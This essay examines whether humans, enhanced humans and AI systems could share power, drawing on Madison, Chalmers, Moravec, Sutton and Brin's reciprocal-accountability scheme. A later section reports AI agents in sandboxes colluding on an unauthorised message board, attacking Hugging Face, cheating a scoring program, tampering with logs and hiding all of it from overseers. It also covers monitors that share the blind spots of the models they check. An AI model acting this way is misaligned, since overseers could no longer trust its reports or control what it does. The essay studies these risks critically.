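# Keeping natural and enhanced humans in a balance of power with AI systems

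## What would it mean for people to share power with AI systems?

In a balance of power, no party can impose its will on the others, because the others can combine to stop it. Scholars of international relations use the term for states, and constitutional thinkers apply a similar idea to the branches of a government. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now extend it to a future in which many AI systems act alongside people, some of whom have brain implants, altered genes or minds that run on computers. The science-fiction author David Brin, for example, proposes that AI systems of similar strength should detect and denounce one another's misconduct.

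Two other hopes for the future, from the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, are better known. LeCun expects AI systems to stay subordinate however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. Hinton thinks an AI system will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) discusses both views. A balance of power would require people to hold something that the other parties must take into account, rather than requiring complete obedience or motherly care from every system.

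### States, and the branches of a state

A balance of power between states does not require equal strength. One state may be much stronger than any of its neighbours, and the balance still holds if some neighbour or alliance could successfully resist it. States that feel threatened can ally against the threatening power, which scholars call balancing, or side with it, which they call bandwagoning. Very weak states are more likely to bandwagon because they add little to an alliance and have much to lose by joining the wrong one. People who had become very weak compared with AI systems might also be inclined to side with the strongest system.

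A balance of power between states can arise without anyone designing it, but a balance within a state has to be designed. The classic account of how to do this is James Madison's essay *The Federalist 51* (1788), a defence of the proposed constitution of the United States. Madison thought that written limits on each department of government (legislature, executive and courts) would not hold by themselves, so the departments had to keep one another within their limits. To do that, each had to be independent. Its members should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of another department, and should not depend on another department for their pay, because a judge whose salary the legislature controlled, for example, would not really be independent of it.

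Officials also needed what Madison called the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment. The means are legal powers, such as a veto. The motive is the official's own ambition, which the constitution ties to the rights of the office. A court, for example, can act as a check only if it has both the power to strike down a law and the will to use that power. Madison added that the means of defence must match the danger of attack.

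In Federalist No. 51, Madison expected the departments of government to be unequal in strength. In a republic the legislature predominates, so he wanted to split it into chambers elected in different ways, and he thought the weaker executive might need strengthening. An absolute veto was the obvious way to do this, but he had doubts about it because an executive might use it too timidly in ordinary times and abuse it in extraordinary ones. He suggested instead linking the executive to the weaker chamber of the legislature, which would give the executive an ally there. This part of the essay is perhaps more useful for thinking about people and AI systems than the famous line about ambition counteracting ambition, because it deals with parties of unequal strength.

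Madison also worried that a majority would oppress a minority. One remedy is a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, but he thought this precarious because the ruler might side with the majority or turn against everyone. He preferred a society with so many different interests that an unjust majority would be hard to assemble. A single benevolent AI guardian placed above everyone resembles the hereditary ruler, so by Madison's reasoning it would be precarious too.

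### What changes when some parties are AI systems

Sharing power with AI systems assumes that they can be parties to an arrangement, which is not obvious. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a practical test that does not depend on consciousness or moral status. Something functions as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around what it does, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass it. A fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze a customer's account passes this test, but a market fails because it coordinates many actors and no identifiable body within it makes the decisions. By this test, some AI systems are already a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises.

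The test is lenient enough that a system can pass it while doing exactly what its owner wants. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, people would be sharing power with those who control it. A balance with AI systems might therefore be partly a balance with the companies and governments that run them.

Copying AI systems undermines Madison's argument about numbers, because he relied on a variety of interests for security. A human population has that variety without anyone's effort. A company can run a thousand copies of one AI model, which may do the work of a thousand people without having a thousand different interests. If one copy misjudges a case, the rest are likely to misjudge it too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that existing institutions run a lower risk of correlated failure, in which many parts fail together, because they consist largely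 of human beings. Copying would also break any scheme that gave each participant one vote, since whoever owned the most computers could run enough copies to form a majority.

Speed matters because a balance of power works only if the other parties notice a threat and combine against it in time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute the masters had, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Smaller differences in speed matter too. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that some systems already act too fast, or on too many cases, for people to review each one. People can still write the rules beforehand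 and sometimes reverse the results.

The relative strength of people and AI may also keep changing. In Mohseni's account, people have two kinds of leverage over AI. It depends on what they supply, such as labour and chips, and they can damage its interests if cooperation breaks down. Bargaining guarantees each side only its "disagreement point", which is what it would have without an agreement. If AI had taken over land or energy that people relied on, that could be less than they had before AI existed, so a peaceful deal that both sides accept could still leave people poorer than before. Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to fade as AI becomes more capable, and once they are gone, people's welfare depends on how much the AI cares about them. The fading is an assumption of the model, not a result, and it could be wrong if new kinds of work for people keep appearing.

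### Being well treated, having a say, and being able to stop something

Discussions of humanity's place in such a future often conflate being treated well, having a formal say, and being able to stop something, though people can have one without the others. Suppose AI systems operate a city's electricity grid. The residents are treated well if the supply is cheap and reliable. They have a formal say if they vote each year on the operating plan. They are able to stop something if they can halt a change to the grid that they object to without losing their electricity in the meantime.

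People can be treated well even after they have lost all real power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a limiting case in which people keep a formal veto that they can never exercise. Their welfare may be perfectly secure, but they are no longer sovereign. Vinge saw something like this as close to the best outcome available to unaltered people, who could hope for benign treatment and perhaps for "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

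A formal say is worth more when it has consequences. Voters influence a government because they can vote it out, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as a limit on what those in power can do. Those in power can also limit the public, for example by restricting speech, and AI may help them more than it helps the public. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws lessons from nuclear non-proliferation, export controls and the boards that approve research on human subjects. It concludes that a veto must be binding and enforceable, because recommendations and voluntary frameworks consistently fail to restrain motivated actors. It also finds that a veto works best at a definite decision point. The non-proliferation regime, for example, restricts uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. These regimes have only partly succeeded, and they were applied to human organisations,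 so they are better evidence of how a veto can work than of whether one would restrain AI systems.

A group can have the power to stop something without having a formal say in it. Workers on strike, for example, can halt a factory even if they have no seat on its board. This power does not guarantee good treatment, since a party that can block the worst proposals may still do badly out of the rest. But it is what both Madison and the theorists of relations between states had in mind, and a balance of power that included people would have to give them some of it.

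### Who the participants could be

In *The Inverted Matrix*, the computer scientist Thomas Dean imagines unaltered humans, cyborgs and AI systems governing the planet together and settling their differences amicably. He thinks people need the help because their instincts evolved for small clans and are poorly suited to decisions that affect billions.

- Unenhanced people, or natural humans, have had no enhancement, meaning a lasting change that raises a person's ability above what it would otherwise be. Some would remain unenhanced by choice and others for lack of access. A juror who weighs the evidence with nothing but her own judgement is an example.
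- People using AI tools work with an AI system through ordinary screens, speech or text, and a person and a system that decide together form a human-AI team. Case (2018), in *How To Become A Centaur*, tells how the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, played the first game between such teams.
- A cyborg is a person whose body or brain works together with built-in technology; a phone or a chatbot does not count. One example is a stroke survivor who communicates through a brain implant, a device in or on the brain that reads or stimulates neural activity.
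- Genetically enhanced people would owe some of their ability to a deliberate change in their genes. A child whose parents had her genome edited before birth to make her more intelligent would be one, though the example is hypothetical.
- An upload would be a mind run on a computer by emulating a particular person's brain. An engineer might go on working in this form after her body had died. This too is hypothetical.
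- AI systems are software that emulates no particular person. A programming agent that a company leaves to write and test code overnight is an example.

The categories overlap, since a cyborg may also use AI tools. Uploads are the hardest to classify because they would have human memories and perhaps human loyalties, but their owners or operators could copy them and run them faster. The points above about copies and speed would therefore apply to them too.

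### Where the idea came from

The idea that people might keep their place by working in partnership with computers is about as old as interactive computing. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set it out in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), and modelled it on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Computers could do that work, he argued, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

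Licklider contrasted this partnership with automated systems in which the remaining human operators merely did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He did not expect the partnership to last for ever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

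Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart made the programme more practical. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defines its subject as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart describes an architect designing a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk calculates, for example, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole combination of a trained person and his tools, language and methods. The computer does not alter the architect's body, and he makes every decision about the building.

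Vinge's aim was much larger. He expected the creation of minds greater than human, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The usual term today is superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. He thought such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. AI was only one way to create greater minds. Another was what he called intelligence amplification, through computer networks, closer links between people and machines, and eventually direct connections to the brain. He suspected this would be easier, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Five years before Kasparov's game, he recommended letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments as one of the modest first steps.

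Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also prove clearly safer than building a mind from scratch, but by the end of the essay he no longer thought so. A reviewer had pointed out to him that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also observed that humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and that a mind built from scratch, without that history, might be more benign.

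In late 2026, AI systems can work on their own for hours, and the length of the tasks they can manage has been growing fast. They outperform human experts in some fields. People still set the systems' goals, as Licklider said they would in the early years.

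## Why should people keep power instead of being looked after?

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked what place people would have in a world with superintelligent systems. He saw four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people and the systems would have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lived in a virtual world. In inferiority, people would share a world with the systems as lesser beings. In integration, people would become superintelligent themselves, through brain enhancement or uploading.

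Chalmers judged the options mainly by self-interest, and on that basis extinction is obviously bad. He thought many people would dislike isolation too, because they would be turning their backs on progress elsewhere. He objected to inferiority because the systems would almost certainly work so much faster than people that a shared world might be unworkable, and because living as inferiors threatened to make people's lives much less significant. He conceded that this option might be more attractive if the systems valued human happiness above all else, but he still much preferred to be their peer, which only integration allowed.

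His list doesn't distinguish inferiority in ability from inferiority in power. People might be slower and less intelligent than AI systems and still be able to stop some of their actions, much as Madison wanted the weaker departments of government to be able to resist the stronger. Rejecting inferiority therefore supports integration only if people can't hold power without matching the systems' intelligence.

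### Would kind superiors diminish a life?

Being less able than others does not by itself seem to make a life worse. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for many years, and people still enjoy the game and take pride in playing it well. Children also live among adults who are better at nearly everything, but childhood is a poor model for permanent inferiority because children grow up, and until then their parents are legally accountable for them.

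The philosopher Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition use a harder case, a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him, so Pettit counts him as unfree. He has to keep the master's goodwill, perhaps by flattering him or not asking for too much. Someone who judges a life only by how it feels will see nothing wrong as long as the slave is content. On most other views he lacks power, though not necessarily intelligence, since he may well be cleverer than his master.

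Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, has a similar objection to living as a pet. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) considers the proposal that many companies should build many AI systems so that none becomes far stronger than the rest. Buterin doubts that this balance would last, and thinks people would be pets even if it did. Iain M. Banks's well-known Culture novels depict that kind of life, in a society of great abundance run by benevolent machine Minds. Buterin wants people to keep "meaningful agency over the world", and thinks they may have to merge with AI to do so, starting with brain implants.

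A well-kept dog may live better than a wild one, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when to have it put down. The owner might turn cruel. Even if he never does, the dog has no say in how its life is run, never agreed to his authority, and cannot correct him when he is wrong about what is good for it. These are separate objections, and an owner could address one without addressing the others.

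### Insurance

An AI system's kindness may lapse if nobody can enforce it. A company might change its system's goals, or a system might fail to pass on its own goals when it builds a successor. Chalmers gave the example of a crisis in which a well-meaning system has to create a more powerful one without time to get the new system's values right. If the new system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, rather than hostile to it, he thought people could not expect to survive in the long run.

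Even a small risk matters over long periods. Suppose the care of people has a one in a thousand chance each year of ending for good. That care would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. This is only an illustration, since a real risk would not stay constant. But if people kept the power to restore the care, they would survive a lapse that they might not survive otherwise.

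The economist Robin Hanson thinks familiar social arrangements could handle the problem. Older generations already face displacement by younger ones, and he suggests that they use legal contracts to pay for the loyalty they want. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers doubts that this would carry over to AI systems much more powerful than people. People might have too little to offer, and the systems might have little reason to respect human law. He points to what happened between indigenous and invading societies. Contracts might still work, but they would leave people dependent on the systems' values, and people wanted insurance against that dependence.

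Even the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed machines as humanity's heirs, did not want people to depend on the machines' generosity. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) looks forward to a "long, comfortable retirement" for the human race, with pensions funded by taxes on robot industries. Only people can ever vote, and their main job as voters is to protect their benefits. Each automated company has human rights and anti-trust law built into its motives, and if one company breaks free, the others act together to suppress it. Most of this protection depends on the built-in motives, so it would be weakest if they failed, which is when people would need it most.

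Letting people keep power also carries a risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records the view that humanity is more likely to destroy itself without superintelligent AI than with it, because AI could deal with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. If that is right, a human veto might block something that would have saved everyone. The size of this risk depends on what people can veto. The power to stop a system from cutting off their food or medicine could protect them from neglect without letting them block a vaccine.

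### Self-government

People who were certain to be treated well would not need power as insurance, but John Stuart Mill thought they would still lose something without it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a despot of superhuman ability who managed all the affairs of a passive people well. Mill expected the people's minds and their concern for others to shrink under such a ruler, because people who have no say in public questions have little reason to think about them.

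Mill's claim is partly a prediction, and it could be wrong, since a wise guardian might keep people's minds active by setting them difficult problems, as a good school does. *AI does not have to kill humans to end the human future* makes a claim that is harder to answer in this way. It suggests that humanity includes the capacity to form judgements, take responsibility and shape the future, as well as a living population. On this view, a guardian's exercises would not be enough, because nothing would depend on how people did them. Many people think about their own lives in this way. A woman who chose the wrong career may wish she had chosen better, but she seldom wishes that a wiser person had had the authority to choose for her.

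The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton doubts that people have much collective control to lose. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that most of humanity has no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. He would rather people concentrated on their own goals and families, which they can control much better. A kind AI system could leave people control over these, so the case for self-government has to be that even a tiny share in public decisions is worth keeping. One reason to keep it is that equal shares give people equal standing, and another is that millions of people using their shares together can remove a government.

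### Legitimacy

A ruler can be wise and kind without having any right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not by itself give anyone authority over others. A doctor who knows exactly what a patient should eat still has no right to force him to eat it. Most theories of democracy trace the right to rule to consent or to a procedure that treats everyone fairly. An AI system would have neither if it seized power or if a company simply put it in charge.

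Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives more support to rule by AI. Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A superintelligent system might easily meet this condition in medicine or engineering. But Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. These surely include whether to have children, but not how thick a bridge should be. The dispute is then about how many public questions fall under the exception.

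There is a little evidence on what people would consent to. Buterin ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would prefer a single body, such as a company, government or multinational organisation, to monopolise AI with a ten-year head start, or AI to be delayed by ten years for everyone. The majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. The polls were small, Twitter users are not typical of the public, and the question was about who should build AI rather than whether AI should govern. Still, the results fit what Buterin later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about why many people distrust plans to put one powerful body in charge of AI. He said they most fear a totalitarian world government that nobody could escape.

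Legitimacy might also require people to share power with AI systems rather than keep all of it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's warning against keeping AI agents in an inferior status. Moravec's voters would do that, and he expected few qualms about it, since engineers could build robots to enjoy the role. But if some AI systems turned out to have interests that mattered morally, they could object to government by people alone for the same reasons that people object to government by AI systems alone.

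### Correcting errors

A mind checks its own work using the same beliefs and standards that produced it. It can catch slips, but if the standards themselves are wrong, the resulting mistakes will look correct to it. A critic with different standards is more likely to notice them. Brin's proposal that AI systems should denounce one another's misconduct also relies on critics having different standards.

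A superintelligent guardian could still make serious mistakes. Moravec expects even his superintelligent machines to make "minor, major and spectacular miscalculations", because thinkers are worst at predicting things more complex than themselves, and a world full of such machines would be more complex than any one of them. He expects the machines that make big mistakes to perish while luckier ones carry on, but if a single guardian were in charge of everyone, there would be no others to carry on.

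Other AI systems could check a guardian AI faster than people could, and probably better, if they were different enough not to make the same mistakes. But human minds have a different origin, so they are less likely to share a machine's blind spots. People also know things about their own lives that a planner may miss. If a new bus timetable leaves night workers stranded, they will be the first to know. Their complaints won't fix the timetable, though, if the planner is free to ignore them. This is a good reason to give people the power to halt decisions that affect them, but not to let them overrule an AI system on questions of physics.

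### Machines as heirs

Moravec thought it would be right for machines to inherit the world. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes human beings as the product of two inheritances, genes and culture. Culture includes everything people pass on through their minds, libraries and computers. It still depends on biological humans, but machines do more of the work each year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can develop without people, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Moravec did not much regret this. He noted that a person's genes usually survive in her relatives, but too much of what she learned dies with her.

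If culture is what matters most about humanity, machines that preserve and extend it have a real claim to be humanity's descendants. The Futurist (1999) quotes Moravec, who describes machines that learn people's skills and share their values as "children of our minds". Adoptive parents do not care less about a child because it lacks their genes, and good parents do not expect to govern their children forever. On this view, people who insist on keeping power are like parents who refuse to give up control of their grown children.

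Sutton reaches a similar conclusion, that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable, in four steps. He argues that nobody has a unified view of how the world should be run or the power to impose one, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He also thinks people should be proud of this succession, because it takes the universe from an age of living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to an age of things that intelligent beings design. He says it is "our choice" whether to see the designed minds as offspring or as strangers.

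These views have gained a following. *Mind Children* and its successors are older, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a recent movement of "AI successionists", some of whom explicitly oppose human suffering while accepting that digital species may replace humanity. Daniel Faggella, the host of The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1994. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium on the idea, where the former congressman Brad Carson protested that AI could simply be a tool. Supporters can see refusing to make way for something better as selfishness on behalf of one's species, a charge that *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) spells out before rejecting it.

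*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that these ideas spread because they are comforting. For example, they offer relief to people who are building something they fear, and they make human obsolescence seem like destiny instead of defeat. This may well be why the ideas spread, but it doesn't show that they are false.

Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but was not reassured. He said that if people knew the next generation would be Nazis, they would be alarmed about handing over power, even though Nazis were human. A successor can be dangerous even if it is related to us. The change could also be bad even if it is inevitable, and Sutton's last step does not establish how much power others would keep. Patel thought people should try to give AI good values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there were any values that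 everyone could agree on. Patel did not think so, but said that parents manage to teach honesty without settling what true morality is.

Moravec's account of the distant future gives another reason for caution. In it, machines leave Earth, redesign themselves repeatedly and compete. Their basic principles change too, and selection determines which ones spread. A being that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and he thinks this may be the routine fate of humans who stay on Earth too long before they transform themselves and leave. He hopes that decency will survive, because a good reputation is valuable to beings that live for ever. But a reputation for fair dealing matters most among those who have something to trade. Machines that began with human values might not keep them, and might have no use for humans.

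Defenders of succession could answer that more intelligent beings would also be morally better. Chalmers traced this question to a dispute between Kant, who thought a fully rational being would be fully moral, and Hume, who thought a perfectly rational being could want anything at all. If Kant was right and rationality grows with intelligence, superintelligent systems might be better than people in every way. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. Because the claim has been disputed for so long, it is a weak basis for a handover that people could not reverse.

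Sutton and his critics are closer on politics than the debate over succession suggests. The abstract of a Sutton talk in *The future of AI* opposes centralised control based on fear and calls for decentralised cooperation, both among people and among AI systems. In the interview he also agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. Succession against the wishes of living people would violate that principle, but their refusal would have little effect unless they had the power to enforce it.

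### Living well when nobody needs people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what people would do if AI went well and technology could do everything better than they could. Work would lose its point first, followed by many other activities. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill had the same effect, and a machine might be better at bringing up children. Bostrom still thinks that life could be extremely good. People could have great pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do. Some tasks would still need a particular person. For example, a bride might want her brother to speak at her wedding even if a machine could give a better speech.

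This is a strong answer to the fear that life without work would be empty, but a weaker defence of giving up power, because people can have power even when nobody needs their labour. Pensioners vote, for example. People living in a utopia would also want some assurance that it would last.

Bostrom's picture is more of a problem for people who value self-government for its own sake. If an AI system would make every public decision better than voters would, voting could become a pastime like golf. It would be more than a pastime only if it could change the result, and then people would sometimes choose worse than the system would have. Anyone who wants real self-government has to accept some worse decisions.

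### People as they are, and those who descend from them

Chalmers and Buterin want people to escape inferiority by changing what they are. That might preserve human memories and values, and perhaps the same individuals, but it would not preserve people as they are now. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future of knowledge or kindness may not mind. Buterin defends humanity as the one thing known to make an earnest effort, at least sometimes, to care about the good. This is a reason to keep any descendant that makes the same effort, and equally any AI system that does, whether or not it descended from people.

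The case for keeping people as they are depends more on the claims of those who are alive. They have plans and attachments that they would lose if something replaced them, however admirable the replacement. The arguments from insurance, self-government and legitimacy all concern the people who have to live under a decision. A woman without enhancements does not govern herself just because her enhanced grandson has a seat in the government. But the argument from error correction supports giving power to anyone who thinks differently and can keep up, and her enhanced descendants might do that better than she could.

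Variety is another reason to keep people as they are, and even someone sympathetic to successors can accept it. In a comment on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a reader imagines a new kind of forest that is better than many existing ones. The reader would be delighted to see it somewhere, even in place of some poorer forests, but would not want it to replace them all. By the same reasoning, the arrival of better minds would be no reason to get rid of every human one. This argument would not protect any particular person, though, since a small population might supply the variety.

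Moravec's plan for Earth shows how far the interests of people and their descendants might diverge. He would let people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being, including the vote, a guaranteed income and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up a home in space. The plan would keep Earth for people more or less as they are, but only if they could enforce it against former humans who had become superintelligent.

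## Would rivalry among AI systems leave room for people?

Moravec's robot companies would suppress any company that broke free, because engineers had built that motive into them. The novelist David Brin wants AI systems to police one another without relying on built-in motives. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* argues that centuries of preaching never restrained the worst rulers, and that ethical rules written into a clever machine will do no better, because the machine will learn to interpret them as it likes. Brin would instead reward AI systems for catching one another misbehaving.

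Brin calls this method reciprocal accountability. He told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the Mindplex podcast that he trusts it because people seldom share delusions and so can correct one another, as rival scientists do. Brin (2026) calls it "the only method that ever tamed human predators". That is probably too strong, since custom and the fear of revolt have also restrained some rulers, but courts and elections have a better record of restraining them than preaching does.

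### Separate AI systems with names and addresses

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul* (2023), Brin complains that nearly everyone pictures the future of AI in one of three ways. In the first, a few companies and governments keep control of the AI systems they own. In the second, AI programs copy themselves without limit and spread into every computer they can reach, like the monster in the 1958 film *The Blob*. In the third, they merge into a single ruler, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Brin compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and doesn't think people would do well under any of them.

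His alternative is a population of separate AI individuals of roughly equal strength. They have to be separate so that each can be rewarded or punished for what it does. If a program cheats a customer and then divides into a thousand copies, it is unclear which copy to punish. A program that can discard its name also has little reason to protect its reputation.

Brin would therefore give each powerful system a registered name and a fixed physical home, a block of memory in one particular computer that he calls a "Soul Kernel". The system could do most of its work elsewhere. A bank considering a loan to an AI system would query the system's kernel, confirm its identity and look up its record. Weaker systems would not need a kernel, but a registered system would have to vouch for them.

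Brin wanted hardware because he expected later AI systems to forge any identity that consists only of code. Even a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is very hard to alter, is secure only according to human theories, which AI systems might surpass. Goertzel preferred cryptography, because power over a physical object comes down to "some guys with guns". Brin wanted a physical object for much the same reason, since people would know where to find the chip of a system that went rogue. A kernel in a known building does give people some power over an AI system, but that power belongs to whoever controls the building, which could be one government.

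Registered systems that exposed wrongdoing would earn rewards such as extra memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would have to list the offences in advance. Brin counts this as an advantage over regulation, which needs political agreement and moves far too slowly for AI. The main penalty would be that people, institutions and well-behaved AI systems would refuse to do business with any system that could not prove its identity. A system that lost its kernel, perhaps after a court judgment, would have to find another trusted host or operate as an outlaw.

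Brin's book *AiLIEN MINDS* (2026) takes the idea further. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), he complains that the chatbot's review missed the main question, which is how to make AI systems hold each other to account after companies and governments have lost control of them. He thinks AI programs are already evolving in a new ecosystem, whose incentives will have more lasting effects than attempts to design good minds. *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (2026) reproduces a second AI-written account of the book, which Brin calls accurate. That account describes his plan for "disputation arenas", formal contests modelled on courtrooms, scientific peer review and markets, which would test both AI systems and proposals for governing them.

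Brin does not think people can get the same result by locking AI systems up. In a May 2026 update to *AIlien Minds*, he discusses a version of Google's Gemini that runs on a single disconnected server. He argues that isolating AI systems rewards those that escape, and that these will be the ancestors of all later systems.

Under this design, if the best informer keeps winning processing power, it will become stronger than the rivals that are supposed to check it. Rewarding denunciations also encourages false ones, as it does among people. A limit on winnings and a penalty for false accusations might solve both problems, but someone would have to enforce them. Refusing to deal with unregistered systems is not easy to sustain either. Brin criticises regulation because some countries and companies will opt out when it suits them, but a business can also gain by quietly hiring a cheap unregistered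 system.

Goertzel saw no technical obstacle to the scheme. He compared it to the rules, already in force in many countries, that require financial firms to know who their customers are. He worried more about adoption, because American businesses might refuse identities from Russia, Iran or North Korea, and the world could split into blocs that did not recognise each other's AI systems.

It is also doubtful whether a kernel would create an individual. One of Brin's readers, commenting on the May update, pointed out that a human mind runs on its own hardware and that an AI system may not. A driving licence identifies one driver because each driver has one body. A single kernel could cover a thousand copies running in different places, and its registration would not show whether the copies were likely to criticise one another or act together.

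### Do AI systems expose one another?

Goertzel pointed out that ten thousand AI systems, unlike ten thousand people, could merge into one mind. Reciprocal accountability would therefore last only if most of the systems wanted to stay separate. Brin replied that a merged mind would have nobody to criticise its delusions. Goertzel agreed that powerful people go wrong this way, but he could imagine an engineered mind that kept itself honest by other means. He still thought reciprocal accountability was essential in the early years of human-level AI, when the systems would be allied with human groups that had their own interests.

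AI systems can stop checking one another without merging if they collude, which means cooperating against the people who rely on the check. Evidence of this comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI*, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

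Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat throughout the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering is especially bad for accountability, because an accuser needs reliable records. The investigation was brief, with six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, though the investigators say they noted any redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

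The agents did not volunteer any of this to the people in charge of them. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes an interview that the journalist Ezra Klein recorded with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner before the report came out. Klein remarked that the agents never asked anyone at the company whether it wanted them to coordinate on a message board, and Toner added that they never even mentioned the board. At least one agent recognised that another was doing something malicious and took no part. That is better than joining in, but Brin's scheme depends on systems that denounce wrongdoing.

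The incident did not test his scheme, however, because the agents all worked for one company on similar tasks and had no obvious reward for reporting one another. Wijk and colleagues thought the main purpose of the attack was to understand how the scoring program worked. If so, the agents had a common interest in beating it. Students who have to reach a fixed pass mark may share their answers, but they have less reason to do so if only the top ten can pass. Putting the agents in separate sandboxes did not make them rivals, and giving systems separate names probably wouldn't either unless they also had something to compete for.

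Rival AI systems can unintentionally help hide one another's errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that AI models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. An AI monitor that shares the blind spots of the system it checks will miss some of that system's errors, however large the reward for reporting them.

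*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, in which a model trained on another model's output could acquire its traits, such as a fondness for owls, from data that seemed unrelated to them. Brin's May update cites such results as a sign that evolution favours hidden forms of reproduction. But Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the two models had different origins, so a fairly simple precaution may be to choose a watchdog from a different family of models than the system it watches.

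### People as allies

Even if AI systems held one another accountable, people might not benefit. In 1215 the English barons forced King John to accept limits on his power in Magna Carta, but the unfree peasants who made up much of the population gained little from it. Brin acknowledged this problem when he told Goertzel that it was not enough for feudal lords to hold each other accountable. Something has to connect the interests of the rivals with the interests of everyone else.

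In *Preparing for our Posthuman Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2016) responds to writers who want to impose human ethics on technology through lists of rules. He thinks people would do better to reward and punish AI systems as customers, voters and jurors. The kind machines would then defeat their unethical competitors because they "will have us" as allies. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* Brin adds that people may be dull and slow by comparison, yet have resources that could tip the balance between AI rivals. He reports that Robin Hanson similarly hopes that minds that are not repulsively evil may attract more allies. Brin admits that people would sometimes fall for tricks and that other AI systems would have to warn them. He concedes that this sounds "iffy" but asks what other leverage people would have.

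People can be useful allies to an AI system only if they have something it needs. Brin's examples on the podcast were electricity, chips and computing time, and he wanted people to keep control of them for another 20 to 30 years. Goertzel objected that "there's no unified us", since some groups of people are trying to kill each other. This is a serious problem for a plan in which humanity bargains as a bloc, but less so for the allies argument, because an AI system could gain an advantage from the support of one country or a few large companies. The benefits might then go only to those allies, and the system could be ruthless towards their enemies.

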